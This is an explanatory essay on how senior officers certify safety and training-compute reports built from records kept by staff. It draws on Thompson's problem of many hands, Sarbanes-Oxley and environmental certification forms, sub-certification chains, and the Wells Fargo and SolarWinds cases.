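# Executive accountability for safety and compute reports built on records kept by staff

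## Why the person who signs a report rarely made its records

Companies report to regulators, investors and the public on matters that no single person in the company has seen in full. A senior officer, such as a chief executive or chief technology officer, signs the report or answers for it. The facts in it come from record-keepers, the employees who create and maintain the logs, test results and accounts. Executive accountability for reports concerns what the officer owes to the people who rely on the report when the officer did not make those records and often cannot check them without help. Accountants and financial regulators have worked on this problem for decades. AI developers now face it when they report on the safety of their models and on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

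Suppose a developer reports to a regulator that training its newest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and that, in safety tests, the model gave no meaningful help to testers who posed as people trying to make a biological weapon. The chief technology officer signs the report and answers for both statements. The operation count matters because laws on frontier AI commonly cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and this developer's figure is just below that threshold.

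Infrastructure engineers made the record behind the compute figure. Software on the company's clusters logs which chips ran which job and for how long. An engineer then picks out the jobs that belong to this model, converts chip time into operations and adds them up. Evaluation staff, who made the record behind the safety finding, chose the test questions, decided how many attempts the model would get, and scored the answers, including ambiguous ones. If something had gone wrong during testing, such as a model reaching a system outside its test environment, incident responders would have kept a third record, probably in a hurry while still trying to stop the problem.

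The officer saw very little of this. She had a draft with one number, a paragraph on the tests, and an email in which a manager said both teams had confirmed the contents. She could have asked for the logs, but a large training effort produces far more of them than one person can read, and reading them takes skills she may not have used for ten years.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes a group of developers who run training many times, with different model types, procedures and settings, and then pick the "best" model by a metric the group has adopted. So by the time a figure reaches the officer who signs the report, someone has already decided which runs count toward it and which score to quote. Some of the records may also come from outside the company. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with responsibility for safety-critical AI systems, counts outside data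 collectors and component suppliers among the contributors.

Real reports have the same structure. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a study of companion chatbots and required Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer its questions. Under the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, each company's answers must be sworn to by an official who "prepared or supervised the preparation" of them from the company's books, records and other material. The order covers safety testing but not compute. For each assessment of a product's harms before release, the FTC asked for the job titles and technical expertise of the people who mainly did the work and, separately, the job title of whoever approved the release. The FTC's staff seem to have assumed that the tester, the approver and the official under oath could be three different people.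 They also told companies to explain how and why any answer was incomplete, which lets the official disclose a gap instead of swearing to an answer that hides it.

### What AI developers now report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives a fair idea of the range of reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers publish frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents. A frontier AI framework is a developer's written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. A transparency report comes out with each new model and, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, summarises the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card, the technical document many developers already publish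 with a model, can serve the same purpose. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as do large developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally.

Compute figures matter mostly because they help determine which developers the rules cover. This is also true of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would use compute as one of its coverage thresholds, along with revenue and expenditure. It would also have a new official in the Commerce Department receive registrations and incident reports.

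An officer can learn what a framework commits the company to by reading it in full. The report's other claims are mostly about things that have already happened, and she knows them only because somebody told her.

Readers outside the company are mostly less able to check a report than the executive who signs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get powers to verify their claims. More outside checking may come. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported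 that six companies had signed on to a plan for independent audits and "robust internal controls". Their chief executives made the deal with President Trump, but other people in their companies will have to run the controls.

### The problem of many hands

The officer in the invented case can delay a release, order a recount or pay for a second test team, but she cannot tell from the figure 9 × 10²⁵ whether it is complete. Suppose part of the training ran on a second cluster whose logs the engineer did not have. That part used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the true total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. The engineer knew there was a gap and typed "main cluster only" next to his figure. A manager copied the figure into the draft but left out the note, so the officer has never heard of a second cluster. The engineer believes he disclosed the problem, and he has no power to delay the filing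 anyway.

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes a similar split in AI companies generally. Engineers who design systems may have limited influence in their organisations, and they may see their responsibility as the quality and safety of a particular product. Managers may see theirs as producing good products and revenue. Neither role obviously includes making sure that caveats reach senior management.

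In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. He wrote that in government, so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many different ways, that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He thought the two usual responses to this problem both distort the idea of responsibility.

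One response is hierarchical and holds the person at the top of the chain of authority responsible for what happens below. This is simple, and there is always someone to name. But Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that when a leader "takes responsibility" as a ritual, the leader typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and the search for the people who contributed often stops there. If the leader is punished, the punishment may fall on someone who could not have prevented the outcome. In the compute case, the officer could publicly take full responsibility for the wrong figure, and nobody would find out that the count omits the second cluster every time.

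The other response is collective and holds only the organisation responsible. Thompson grants that this avoids singling out an individual unfairly, and that the organisation is best able to pay compensation and carry out reforms. He objects that it leaves everyone inside the organisation equally to blame or equally excused, so the engineer who typed the caveat is treated the same as the manager who dropped it. Individuals are also still penalised, because the organisation's members bear the cost of a fine. Thompson accepts sanctions on organisations but objects to sanctioning them alone.

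Thompson's example of what goes wrong is the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. Its analysis of management failures therefore described information that had not been shared without identifying who had failed to share it, and a reader could not tell which offices to redesign. One of the commission's co-chairs said later that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson calls the decision understandable but still thinks it was a mistake.

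*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) proposes personal responsibility on ordinary moral terms. People are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The paper argues that this standard is more workable in a large company than it looks, provided the outcome is described narrowly enough. There may be no answer to who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but there may well be an answer to who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. The same approach works for reports. In the compute case, there is no good answer to who caused the false filing, but there is a short answer to who removed the words "main cluster only".

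Some philosophers think Thompson conceded too much. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that claims of an "in principle" shortfall in individual responsibility are hasty and come mainly from faulty method. Their later work separates two situations called "many hands": a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. False reports seem to involve fragmented responsibility far more often than a void, with the engineer responsible for an incomplete count, the manager for a lost caveat, and the officer for signing without asking what the number left out.

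Thompson accepts that in a large disaster the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's individual fault. He also accepts that people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while people with the power did not know, though he adds that they usually should have. So besides assigning responsibility for past harm, he wants organisations to name in advance the people who will oversee the structure itself. He admits the irony that this means "creating more hands" with more precisely defined duties. Any AI developer will also find this awkward to arrange, because the overseer should be independent of the people whose work is under review, yet most of what the overseer needs to know comes from being close to them.

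### Doing the work, explaining it, and taking the punishment

"The officer is accountable for the compute figure" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them without noticing. It can mean that she must do the work or make sure it gets done, that she must explain the figure when the regulator asks, or that she faces the consequences if it is wrong.

Thompson uses "responsibility" to mean having contributed to an outcome, and "accountability" to mean having to answer for it or face sanctions over it. For company reports, it helps to separate answering from being penalized, because they often fall to different parties. In the compute case, the engineer has to do the counting. The officer has to explain when the regulator asks about the second cluster, but will need the engineer's help to explain it well. Any fine may go to the company, with no individual paying anything.

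The duty to do the work is the one an organisation can settle earliest. *What's my role?* proposes a model of role responsibility for deciding who must do what while a company is still building the system. The duty to explain is closer to what Thompson, in *Restoring Responsibility*, asks of anyone who holds power in an institution, which is to acknowledge their decisions and justify them to the people affected. An officer can meet that duty without doing the count herself, as long as she understands how it works and where it is weak.

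Thompson argues that sanctions should follow contribution. If they fall on people who could not reasonably see themselves as responsible, he says, the incentive to behave well weakens. This argument rests on how incentives ought to work, and it needs evidence from actual penalties before anyone relies on it heavily.

### Kinds of liability and kinds of error

Under entity liability, the company alone pays the fine or damages, or loses a licence. Individual liability falls on a named person, who may pay a fine personally, lose the right to hold office or go to prison. A legal system can use both for the same false report. Thompson notes that the organisation is sometimes the only feasible defendant, and that suing it may be a necessary complement to holding its officers liable. The many-hands problem is another reason to hold the company liable, because it is usually far easier to show that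 the company filed a wrong number than to show which of fifteen people made it wrong. But shareholders and current staff then bear the penalty, while the manager who dropped the caveat may have left for a competitor.

How much blame each of these people deserves depends on the kind of error. An honest error is a false statement by someone who believed it and had taken proper care. The engineer made an honest error if the second cluster's logging software had a fault that no competent engineer would have spotted. A careless error is a false statement by someone who believed it but missed a mistake that a competent person in the same position would have caught. The manager who copied the figure but not the note beside it probably made a careless error. A deliberate falsehood is a statement that the speaker knows to be untrue. The manager's report would have been a deliberate falsehood if the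 manager had deleted the note because 1.1 × 10²⁶ would have brought the company under the law.

Officers will mostly plead ignorance, often truthfully. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An officer who arranges for bad news to reach her deputy but never her has not lied, but she chose not to know, so he does not excuse her. Ignorance is negligent if mistakes of the general kind that occurred were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish fast, even if the executive could not have foreseen a particular subordinate's act. A compute total a tenth below a legal threshold, from a team that knows the threshold, seems a plausible example of such a mistake.

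The three labels apply to people, so more than one can apply to the same report. If the manager deleted the note on purpose and the officer asked sensible questions but received false answers, the same number is a deliberate falsehood by the manager and an honest error by the officer. The falsehood can also be the officer's, as when careful engineers keep accurate logs and the officer changes the figure the night before the filing.

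## What an officer's signature certifies

The officer in the compute case signed for a total that left out a whole cluster. Whether she made a false statement depends on the words above her signature, and those words differ a good deal from one law to another. A certification is a signed statement by a named person that a report, or the process behind it, meets a stated standard. It can vouch for any of these:

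- the content: the report is true, usually as far as the signer knows;
- the system: the company has procedures that ought to produce accurate reports, and they work;
- the inquiry: the signer asked the people who would know, and their answers support the report.

Suppose the officer had certified only that, to her knowledge, 9 × 10²⁵ operations was the right figure. That statement would have been accurate, because she had never heard of the second cluster. If she had certified that the company had a sound system for reporting compute, that would have been much harder to defend, since a manager had dropped an engineer's caveat and nobody noticed. If she had certified that she had questioned the people who did the counting, that would have been false, because all she had was an email from a manager.

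Most certificates in use mix these elements, sometimes within one sentence.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley certificate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, now in the U.S. Code (2010), required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules under which a company's chief executive and chief financial officer each certify its annual and quarterly reports. The current form, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), has five numbered paragraphs, and each officer signs a separate copy. The SEC barred any change to the wording, even one that seemed inconsequential, when it introduced the certificate in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). A chief executive also cannot have a deputy sign under a power of attorney, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification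 of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*.

In paragraph 1 the officer certifies that she has reviewed the report, but not that she has looked at the ledgers behind it. For foreign companies' annual reports, the SEC estimated that certification would add five hours of work per report, for "reading and thinking critically". That is enough time to read a finished document carefully, but far too little to test the records.

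In paragraphs 2 and 3, the officer certifies that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. The officer also certifies that the financial information "fairly presents" the company's condition, results and cash flows. An officer cannot defend misleading accounts by showing that every entry followed generally accepted accounting principles, because the SEC also expects suitable accounting policies and whatever further disclosure investors need for a complete picture. A compute report would fail a similar test if engineers added up the total correctly but included only one of two clusters.

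Both paragraphs begin "Based on my knowledge". The SEC's only explanation was that the phrase was not meant to change officers' existing duties. Taken alone, the phrase has the awkward effect of letting an officer safely sign more when she knows less.

Paragraph 4 goes a long way towards fixing this. In it the officers accept responsibility for two sets of controls, and state that they designed these controls or had them designed under their supervision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controls and procedures* defines both sets:

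- Disclosure controls are the procedures by which a company records, processes, summarizes and reports, on time, everything it has to disclose.
- Internal control over financial reporting is narrower. It gives reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable, and it includes keeping records that reflect the company's transactions "in reasonable detail".

The SEC created the wider category because it believed Congress wanted senior officers to certify non-financial information too. A finding about a product's safety would be information of this kind if the company had to disclose it to investors.

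For an officer who depends on staff, the most important words are in paragraph 4(a), which says disclosure controls must ensure that material information "is made known to us by others within those entities". So she also certifies the route by which information reaches her. If a serious problem never reached her, she can still argue that her statement about content was true to her knowledge, but then she has to explain why the route failed. In the compute case, whatever route existed, the words "main cluster only" were lost before they reached the officer.

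The officers also certify in paragraph 4 that they have evaluated the disclosure controls as of the end of the period and have published their conclusions in the report. An officer who concludes that the controls do not work can report that and still sign truthfully. At most US companies, management evaluates the disclosure controls every quarter, with both officers taking part, and evaluates the financial controls once a year against a recognized framework. In 2002 the SEC declined to prescribe how companies should evaluate their disclosure controls, but it recommended a committee to decide what is material and report to senior management. Finally, the officers certify that the report discloses any change in the latest quarter that has materially affected the financial controls or is reasonably likely to.

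In paragraph 5, the officers certify that they have disclosed to the auditors and the board's audit committee all significant deficiencies and material weaknesses in the financial controls that are reasonably likely to harm the company's ability to report financial information. They also certify that they have disclosed any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. An officer can certify this with confidence because she knows whether she made the disclosure. But paragraph 5 covers only internal control over financial reporting, so it doesn't require officers to disclose a known flaw in how the company collects non-financial information.

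In a section 302 certificate, the officer thus certifies both the report's content and the system of controls behind it. The officer does not certify having questioned anyone, although it would be hard to evaluate the controls without asking questions.

The SEC did account for reliance on others in one variant of the form. Asset-backed securities pay investors out of a pool of loans or similar assets, and the person who signs the annual report often gets the data from other companies. When those companies are unaffiliated, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the signer to state that she has "reasonably relied" on their information and to name them. The accompanying note explains that the signer must sometimes rely on parties outside her control. The form also changes with how close the signer is to the work. A signer from the servicer, the firm that collects the payments, certifies that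 she is responsible for reviewing the servicing and bases her statement on compliance reviews. A signer from the depositor, which put the assets into the pool, may base her statement on her knowledge and the servicer's compliance statement.

No equivalent clause covers reliance on the signer's own employees. The SEC seems to have assumed that an officer controls her staff well enough not to need one. She does control their instructions and pay, but she has less control over what they know.

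### What section 906 adds

Section 906 of the same act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a second statement, certifying that the report "fully complies" with the securities law's reporting requirements and that its information fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. The two officers may sign a joint statement. The full text of Section 906 is in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

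This certificate covers only the report's content, and it omits the qualifier "based on my knowledge". The officer's knowledge matters only for the penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If she does so "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. The difference between these tiers is not obvious, since someone who signs a statement she knows is wrong has usually done so on purpose.

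An officer who signs a false section 906 statement believing it to be true commits no crime under the section. If the compute report had carried such a statement, the chief technology officer would have declared something untrue, without qualification, but would not have faced these penalties because nobody had told her about the second cluster. The penalties apply only to officers who know the statement is false, and the section does not require the others to investigate.

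The two certificates also carry different liability. A false section 302 certificate can expose an officer to action by the SEC and to private lawsuits for securities fraud. A false section 906 statement mainly exposes the officer to criminal prosecution. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts the statement from Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, under which investors can sue over misleading statements in documents filed with the SEC.

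### Certificates for people who depend on samples and meters

Environmental regulators have a problem closer to that of AI developers. A factory with a permit to discharge waste water reports measurements, and the person who signs the report probably did not collect the samples. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Signatories to permit applications and reports* contains a certificate written on that assumption.

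The signer certifies that the document was "prepared under my direction or supervision", following "a system designed to assure that qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information". She also certifies that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, the information is "true, accurate, and complete", after questioning the people who manage the system or those "directly responsible for gathering the information". She acknowledges that there are significant penalties for false information, including possible fine and imprisonment for knowing violations.

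This short paragraph covers the system for collecting the data, the signer's inquiry and the report's content, in that order. The signer bases her belief about the data on what she asked, and she trusts the answers because qualified people were working within a designed system. Under section 302, by contrast, an officer certifies her knowledge of the content without saying how she got that knowledge.

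The weak point is the word "or", which lets the signer question either the people who manage the system or the people who gathered the data. In the compute case, the officer could have asked the manager whether the total was complete, received a sincere yes, and signed truthfully. If she had asked the engineer, he would probably have told her that the total covered only the main cluster.

The rule also limits who may sign. A corporation's permit application must be signed by a president, vice-president or similar officer, or by the manager of a facility, if that manager can make major decisions about it and can ensure that staff set up systems to gather complete and accurate information. The same people may sign routine reports or authorize someone else to do so. The authorization must be in writing, with a copy to the regulator, and must name a person or position responsible for the facility's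 overall operation or the company's environmental matters. The signer can therefore be someone who works closer to the records than a senior executive does, but must still have real authority. A plant manager has a fair chance of both knowing about a defect and being able to fix it, and Thompson found that this combination is often missing.

Federal greenhouse-gas reporting relies instead on a designated representative, who does not have to be a senior officer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization and responsibilities of the designated representative*, each facility or supplier has "one and only one designated representative" at a time, though it may also name an alternate. The owners and operators choose the representative by a binding agreement and are bound by whatever the representative submits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will not accept a report unless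 the representative or the alternate has signed it.

The representative certifies, under penalty of law, that she has "personally examined" and is familiar with the information in the submission and its attachments. She also certifies, based on her inquiry of "those individuals with primary responsibility for obtaining the information", that it is true, accurate and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief. She makes no claim about a system for gathering the information. She must question more suitable people than the water-permit certificate requires, because questioning a middle manager would not be enough unless the manager had collected the data. The personal examination is less demanding than it sounds, because it covers only what the company submits. She could examine a total carefully without learning what someone had left out of it.

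The delegation rules weaken the certification further. A representative may name agents to make electronic submissions, but she must agree in advance that each one will count as "certified, signed, and submitted by me". As the rule reads, the law could treat her as having personally examined a report that she never opened. Delegation is convenient for a company with dozens of sites, and the advance agreement protects the regulator because the representative cannot disown the filing. But the certification then shows who is responsible for the report, not whether she examined it. Sarbanes-Oxley prevents this by banning signing by power of attorney.

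Far fewer companies may soon have to certify greenhouse-gas reports. In September 2025 EPA proposed permanently removing the reporting program's obligations for 46 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). EPA has meanwhile moved the deadline for reports covering 2025 from March to October 30, 2026.

### Newer forms

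In 2019 Facebook agreed to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required the company to pay a $5 billion civil penalty. The settlement also resolved claims that Facebook's officers and directors had violated the earlier order before June 12, 2019. But according to the FTC's fact sheet, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must now certify that Facebook is complying with the new order, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

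The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which put the new terms into force, names Zuckerberg in its definition of the principal executive officer for as long as he is chief executive or president. It describes him as acting "solely in his official capacity", so he signs on the company's behalf, even though he could face personal consequences for a false certification.

Facebook's chief executive certifies that the company complies with an order, which is mostly a claim about its privacy program. The order requires Facebook to run a comprehensive program and document it in writing, including any known measures that would have reduced a privacy risk but that the company did not adopt, and why. An investigator can therefore see what the staff considered and turned down. The chief executive must also review material privacy risks and decisions every quarter, and he receives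 the written privacy reviews of new products. After a year of this, he would find it hard to argue that nobody had told him about a major risk. He does not control the independent privacy committee or the outside assessor, so the people who check the program do not depend on him for their positions.

New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500.17, lets a company that cannot certify compliance file a separate form acknowledging non-compliance. The certification again mostly covers a system, here the company's cybersecurity arrangements. Without the second form, a company that finds a gap just before the deadline must repair it in a hurry, file nothing, or have someone sign a false statement. Sarbanes-Oxley uses a single form but lets officers report on it that their controls are ineffective, and the FTC's order to the chatbot companies let them explain incomplete answers.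 Whether companies use such an option depends on what happens to those that do. If only acknowledgements lead to investigations, executives will learn to certify compliance instead.

California's privacy regulations require an executive to attest to the company's risk assessments. The attestation covers particular pieces of work, so it is closer to a certificate of content than to one about a system. A risk assessment is also closer than a waste water sample to what AI developers have to report, because it contains judgements about what might happen. An executive can know that her staff carried out an assessment and that the filing describes it correctly, but neither she nor her staff can know in the same way that the risk is low. If the attestation's wording combines these claims, she has to swear to a prediction as well as to facts she can check.

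### The federal forms compared

Certificates also differ in the records required to support them. For section 302, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal control over financial reporting* requires companies to keep evidence, including documentation, that reasonably supports management's assessment of the financial controls. The two environmental signature rules do not themselves require record-keeping.

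| Certificate | Signer | Object certified | Inquiry required | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, separately | Content, to the signer's knowledge; controls; disclosure of weaknesses and fraud | Review of the report and evaluation of controls; no express duty to question staff | Evidence supporting the assessment of financial controls |
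| Sarbanes-Oxley section 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, jointly or separately | Content, with no knowledge qualifier | None stated | None stated in the section |
| Water permit | Responsible corporate officer or authorized representative | System, inquiry, and content to the best of knowledge and belief | Questions to the system's managers or to the people who gathered the data | None stated in the signature rule |
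| Greenhouse gas | Designated representative or alternate | Inquiry, and content to the best of knowledge and belief | Personal examination of the submission, and questions to the people mainly responsible for obtaining the data | None stated in the signature rule |
| FTC order on Facebook | Chief executive | Compliance with the order | Quarterly review of privacy risks and decisions | Written privacy program and reviews, with reasons for rejecting known safeguards |

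On both environmental forms, the signer certifies that she made an inquiry, but neither signature rule requires her to record whom she asked or what they answered. If the figure later proves wrong, the regulator may have to rely on her account and the staff's account of that inquiry.

### Wording for a signer who cannot test the data

The water-permit certificate is the best starting point for an officer who cannot check the data herself. She can know from her own experience whether she supervised the work, whether the company has a system with qualified people in it, and whether she asked about the result. If she certifies any of these falsely, the fault is fairly clearly hers. If she instead certifies only that the report is accurate to her knowledge, she has an incentive not to learn about problems, because ignorance protects her. Without the words "to her knowledge", she has to swear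 to something she cannot establish.

The wording would need two changes. The signer should have to question the people who produced the data, as under the greenhouse-gas rule, and asking their manager should not be enough. If the answers reveal a gap, the wording should also give her a way to disclose it, as New York allows. For the compute report, one sentence would achieve much of this: "I asked the engineers who counted the operations which runs and clusters their total leaves out, and this report includes their answers." The officer can write that truthfully even if she can't read the logs, and in the invented case, asking the engineers would very likely have revealed the second cluster.

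Regulators want the right number, and an officer's statements about the system and her inquiry can all be true while the number is wrong. This is a reason to keep a clause about the report's content, qualified by her knowledge and belief, and to hold the company liable for the figure whatever she knew. It does not justify making her guarantee the number personally, because her guarantee adds no information that the engineers did not already have.

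A more serious weakness is that neither environmental signature rule specifies how much "inquiry" is enough, or what the signer should do about an evasive answer, so an officer could phone the engineer, ask whether everything was fine, and sign. The term "a system" is nearly as vague. The claim about the system also makes sense only if the signer has authority over it. A chief technology officer who can order a recount or change how staff keep the logs could make that claim honestly, but a general counsel who signs because filings go through the legal department probably could not.

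An officer can certify some parts of a report without qualification. For example, she can compare the published version of a frontier AI framework with the version the company approved and certify that they are the same. If a report contains both a framework and a compute total, the certification could reasonably use different wording for each.

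## How assurances pass from record-keepers to the officer

An officer who asks sensible questions can still get a wrong answer, because the people she asks may only know what somebody else told them. Listed companies usually have a more formal version of the manager's email in the compute case. Managers sign their own statements, a committee reads the draft, and the senior officer signs last. Even if the AI developer had followed this process, the words "main cluster only" could still have been dropped before the information reached the officer.

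### From the log to the signature

The chain starts with the raw job logs. Software writes them while each job runs, before anyone knows whether the compute total will matter, so they are usually the most trustworthy evidence the company has. But the logs cover only machines that run the logging software, so nobody could learn from them about a second cluster that doesn't run it.

The engineer makes several judgements when he turns the logs into a figure. He decides which jobs belong to the model, how to count a run that crashed and restarted, and how fast to assume the chips were working. A reader who sees only the total, 9 × 10²⁵ operations, can't tell what he decided. If the engineer keeps his spreadsheet and the query that pulled the logs, a colleague can redo the count a year later. The company has no record of how he got the total from the logs if all he does is paste it into a chat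 message.

The manager reviewed the draft next. He could have recounted a sample of jobs or compared the total with what the company paid for chip time, and either check might have revealed the second cluster. He did a quicker check, confirming only that the number in the draft matched the number in the spreadsheet. Any of these reviews would have left the same evidence, his initials and a date. He also left out the engineer's note because the draft had a space for a number but none for a comment.

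The head of infrastructure then signs a sub-certification, an internal statement that the senior officer will rely on when signing their own certificate. A named person has now accepted responsibility for the figure, but the form leaves out nearly all the remaining detail because it uses standard wording and covers much more than that one number. The company keeps the signed form, which documents what the head of infrastructure was willing to sign but is weak evidence that the total is right.

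The draft then goes to a disclosure committee of lawyers, finance staff and technical managers, who decide what the company has to disclose. Because its members come from different departments, the committee can add information that nobody below it could. For example, someone from finance may remember paying for a second cluster. But the members see a draft and some summaries, and they will mostly discuss what is in them. The minutes may list the committee's decisions but omit a doubt that two members settled outside the meeting.

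The officer receives the draft, a set of signed forms and perhaps a covering memo. She has the authority to stop the filing, but almost all her evidence now consists of other people's signatures, and the engineer's spreadsheet is four steps back in the chain.

Some detail has to be lost between the record-keepers and the officer, because the officer would not have time to read every record. But when people shorten a report, they cut its caveats first.

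### What a stack of signatures is worth

Companies adopted sub-certifications to support the certificates their officers sign under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though the Act does not require sub-certifications. The signers are typically the heads of business units, their finance managers, and the heads of functions such as legal or security. In a large company, each signer may collect similar forms from the managers below them.

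A signer usually states that she has read the parts of the draft that concern her area, that she knows of no material error or omission in them, and that she has reported any fraud or control weakness she knows of. If she can't state all of that, she lists an exception on the form. Someone in legal or finance then has to correct the draft, disclose the problem, or write down why it doesn't matter before the filing.

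Exceptions are the useful part of the sign-off, but managers have reasons not to raise them. An exception delays the filing and brings questions from lawyers, while a clean form takes a minute. Asking each signer which clusters the total leaves out would also help here, because the signer has to answer even if the answer is "none", and a manager who doesn't know has to find out.

A report with five signatures may have been checked much less than it appears. Suppose five people sign a report, and each would catch half of all errors if they checked it. If all five check independently, about 3% of errors get through. If one checks and the other four sign because the person below them signed, 50% get through. The officer sees five signatures in both cases. Even five careful people may add little if they all compare the draft with the same spreadsheet, because none of them will notice what the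 engineer never put into it.

Sub-certifications are also useful after something goes wrong, because they show who vouched for what. This helps an investigator and may help the officer defend herself, though how much it helps her depends on the legal tests for reliance.

### Wells Fargo: an assurance from the person with most to lose

Wells Fargo told investors that its strategy was cross-selling, which meant selling existing customers more products that they needed. It measured success by the number of products per household and described these as products that customers "used". But its staff worked under heavy sales targets, and many opened accounts that customers never used or had never asked for. The bank still counted these accounts in the metric while it was firing more than 1,000 bankers a year for sales misconduct.

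Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that did the selling, and John Stumpf was the chief executive who certified the company's reports. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of John G. Stumpf* (2020), Tolstedt gave Stumpf a sub-certification for the second quarter of 2015 stating that she had reviewed the draft report for accuracy and that it contained no materially misleading statements or omissions. It was dated August 5, the day Wells Fargo filed the report. She gave him another on November 4, the day the company filed its next report. A chief executive can do little with an assurance on the day of the filing, although Stumpf could have started asking earlier.

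Tolstedt was well placed to sign because few people knew more about her division's sales, but she was also vouching for a number that investors used to judge that division.

Stumpf had plenty of reasons to ask someone else. The Los Angeles Times had reported firings and "ghost accounts" in 2013. In the spring of 2015, the chair of the board's risk committee complained to him twice that Tolstedt's presentations played down the problem. Los Angeles sued the bank in May, and in June the bank's main regulator criticised a lack of transparency in the Community Bank. By then Stumpf had told the chief risk officer to take over the misconduct problem from Tolstedt. Less than three months later, he accepted her word on a metric that the misconduct had inflated. It is hard to see why he relied on her account of the metric if he already doubted her account of the misconduct.

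In January 2016, Tolstedt's team proposed a new metric that counted only products in active use, and showed Stumpf both versions for the third quarter of 2015. The published figure was 6.13 products per household, nearly a fifth higher than the 5.17 in active use. In February the bank published 6.11 in its annual report, again falsely describing the products as "used". Tolstedt sub-certified the report, and Stumpf certified it even though he had already seen the active-use figure.

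Tolstedt's last sub-certification may be the oddest. Wells Fargo had announced that she would leave her position on July 31, 2016, but the report it filed on August 4 relied partly on her assurance about the Community Bank. The report introduced a narrower definition of "household", which raised the figure for February 2016 from 6.09 to 6.28, and did not mention the active-use metric.

Other senior officers had reassured Stumpf too. But the SEC found that the Community Bank's leaders had played down the problems in the same way to others in the company whose job was to catch them. So some of the other assurances probably repeated what the Community Bank had said and were not independent confirmation. The SEC concluded that Stumpf's reliance on these people was unreasonable.

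The SEC (2020) alleged that Tolstedt knew the statements were false or was reckless in not knowing, while Stumpf "should have known" that they were misleading. Stumpf paid $2.5 million for violations that require only negligence. Tolstedt agreed to pay a $3 million penalty, give up about $1.5 million plus interest, and accept a permanent ban on serving as an officer or director (SEC, *Former Wells Fargo Senior Executive Carrie Tolstedt Agrees to Settle*, 2023). Neither admitted the SEC's claims. This account therefore comes from the regulator and was not tested at trial, though much of it rests on dated documents.

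### SolarWinds: when only the specialist can judge

A chief executive can form some opinion of a sales figure. She will find it much harder to judge whether the company controls access to its systems properly, and will tend to accept what the head of security says.

In December 2020 SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed that attackers had compromised one of its main products. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer. It alleged that Brown had described the company's critical assets internally as very vulnerable while promoting a "Security Statement" on its website that gave a far better impression. It also alleged that he had signed sub-certifications about security controls, which executives relied on for the company's filings. If the SEC was right, the misleading assurances began with Brown, the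 company's security expert, and nobody above him was well placed to notice.

On July 18, 2024, a federal court in New York dismissed part of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and Brown, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. The fraud claims over the Security Statement survived because the SEC had alleged enough to suggest that Brown knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and the court attributed his state of mind to the company. The court dismissed the claims over SolarWinds' December 2020 filings and over its other public statements before the attack, which it considered too vague to mislead anyone. It also rejected the claims about disclosure controls and held that the law on internal accounting controls does not cover cybersecurity controls.

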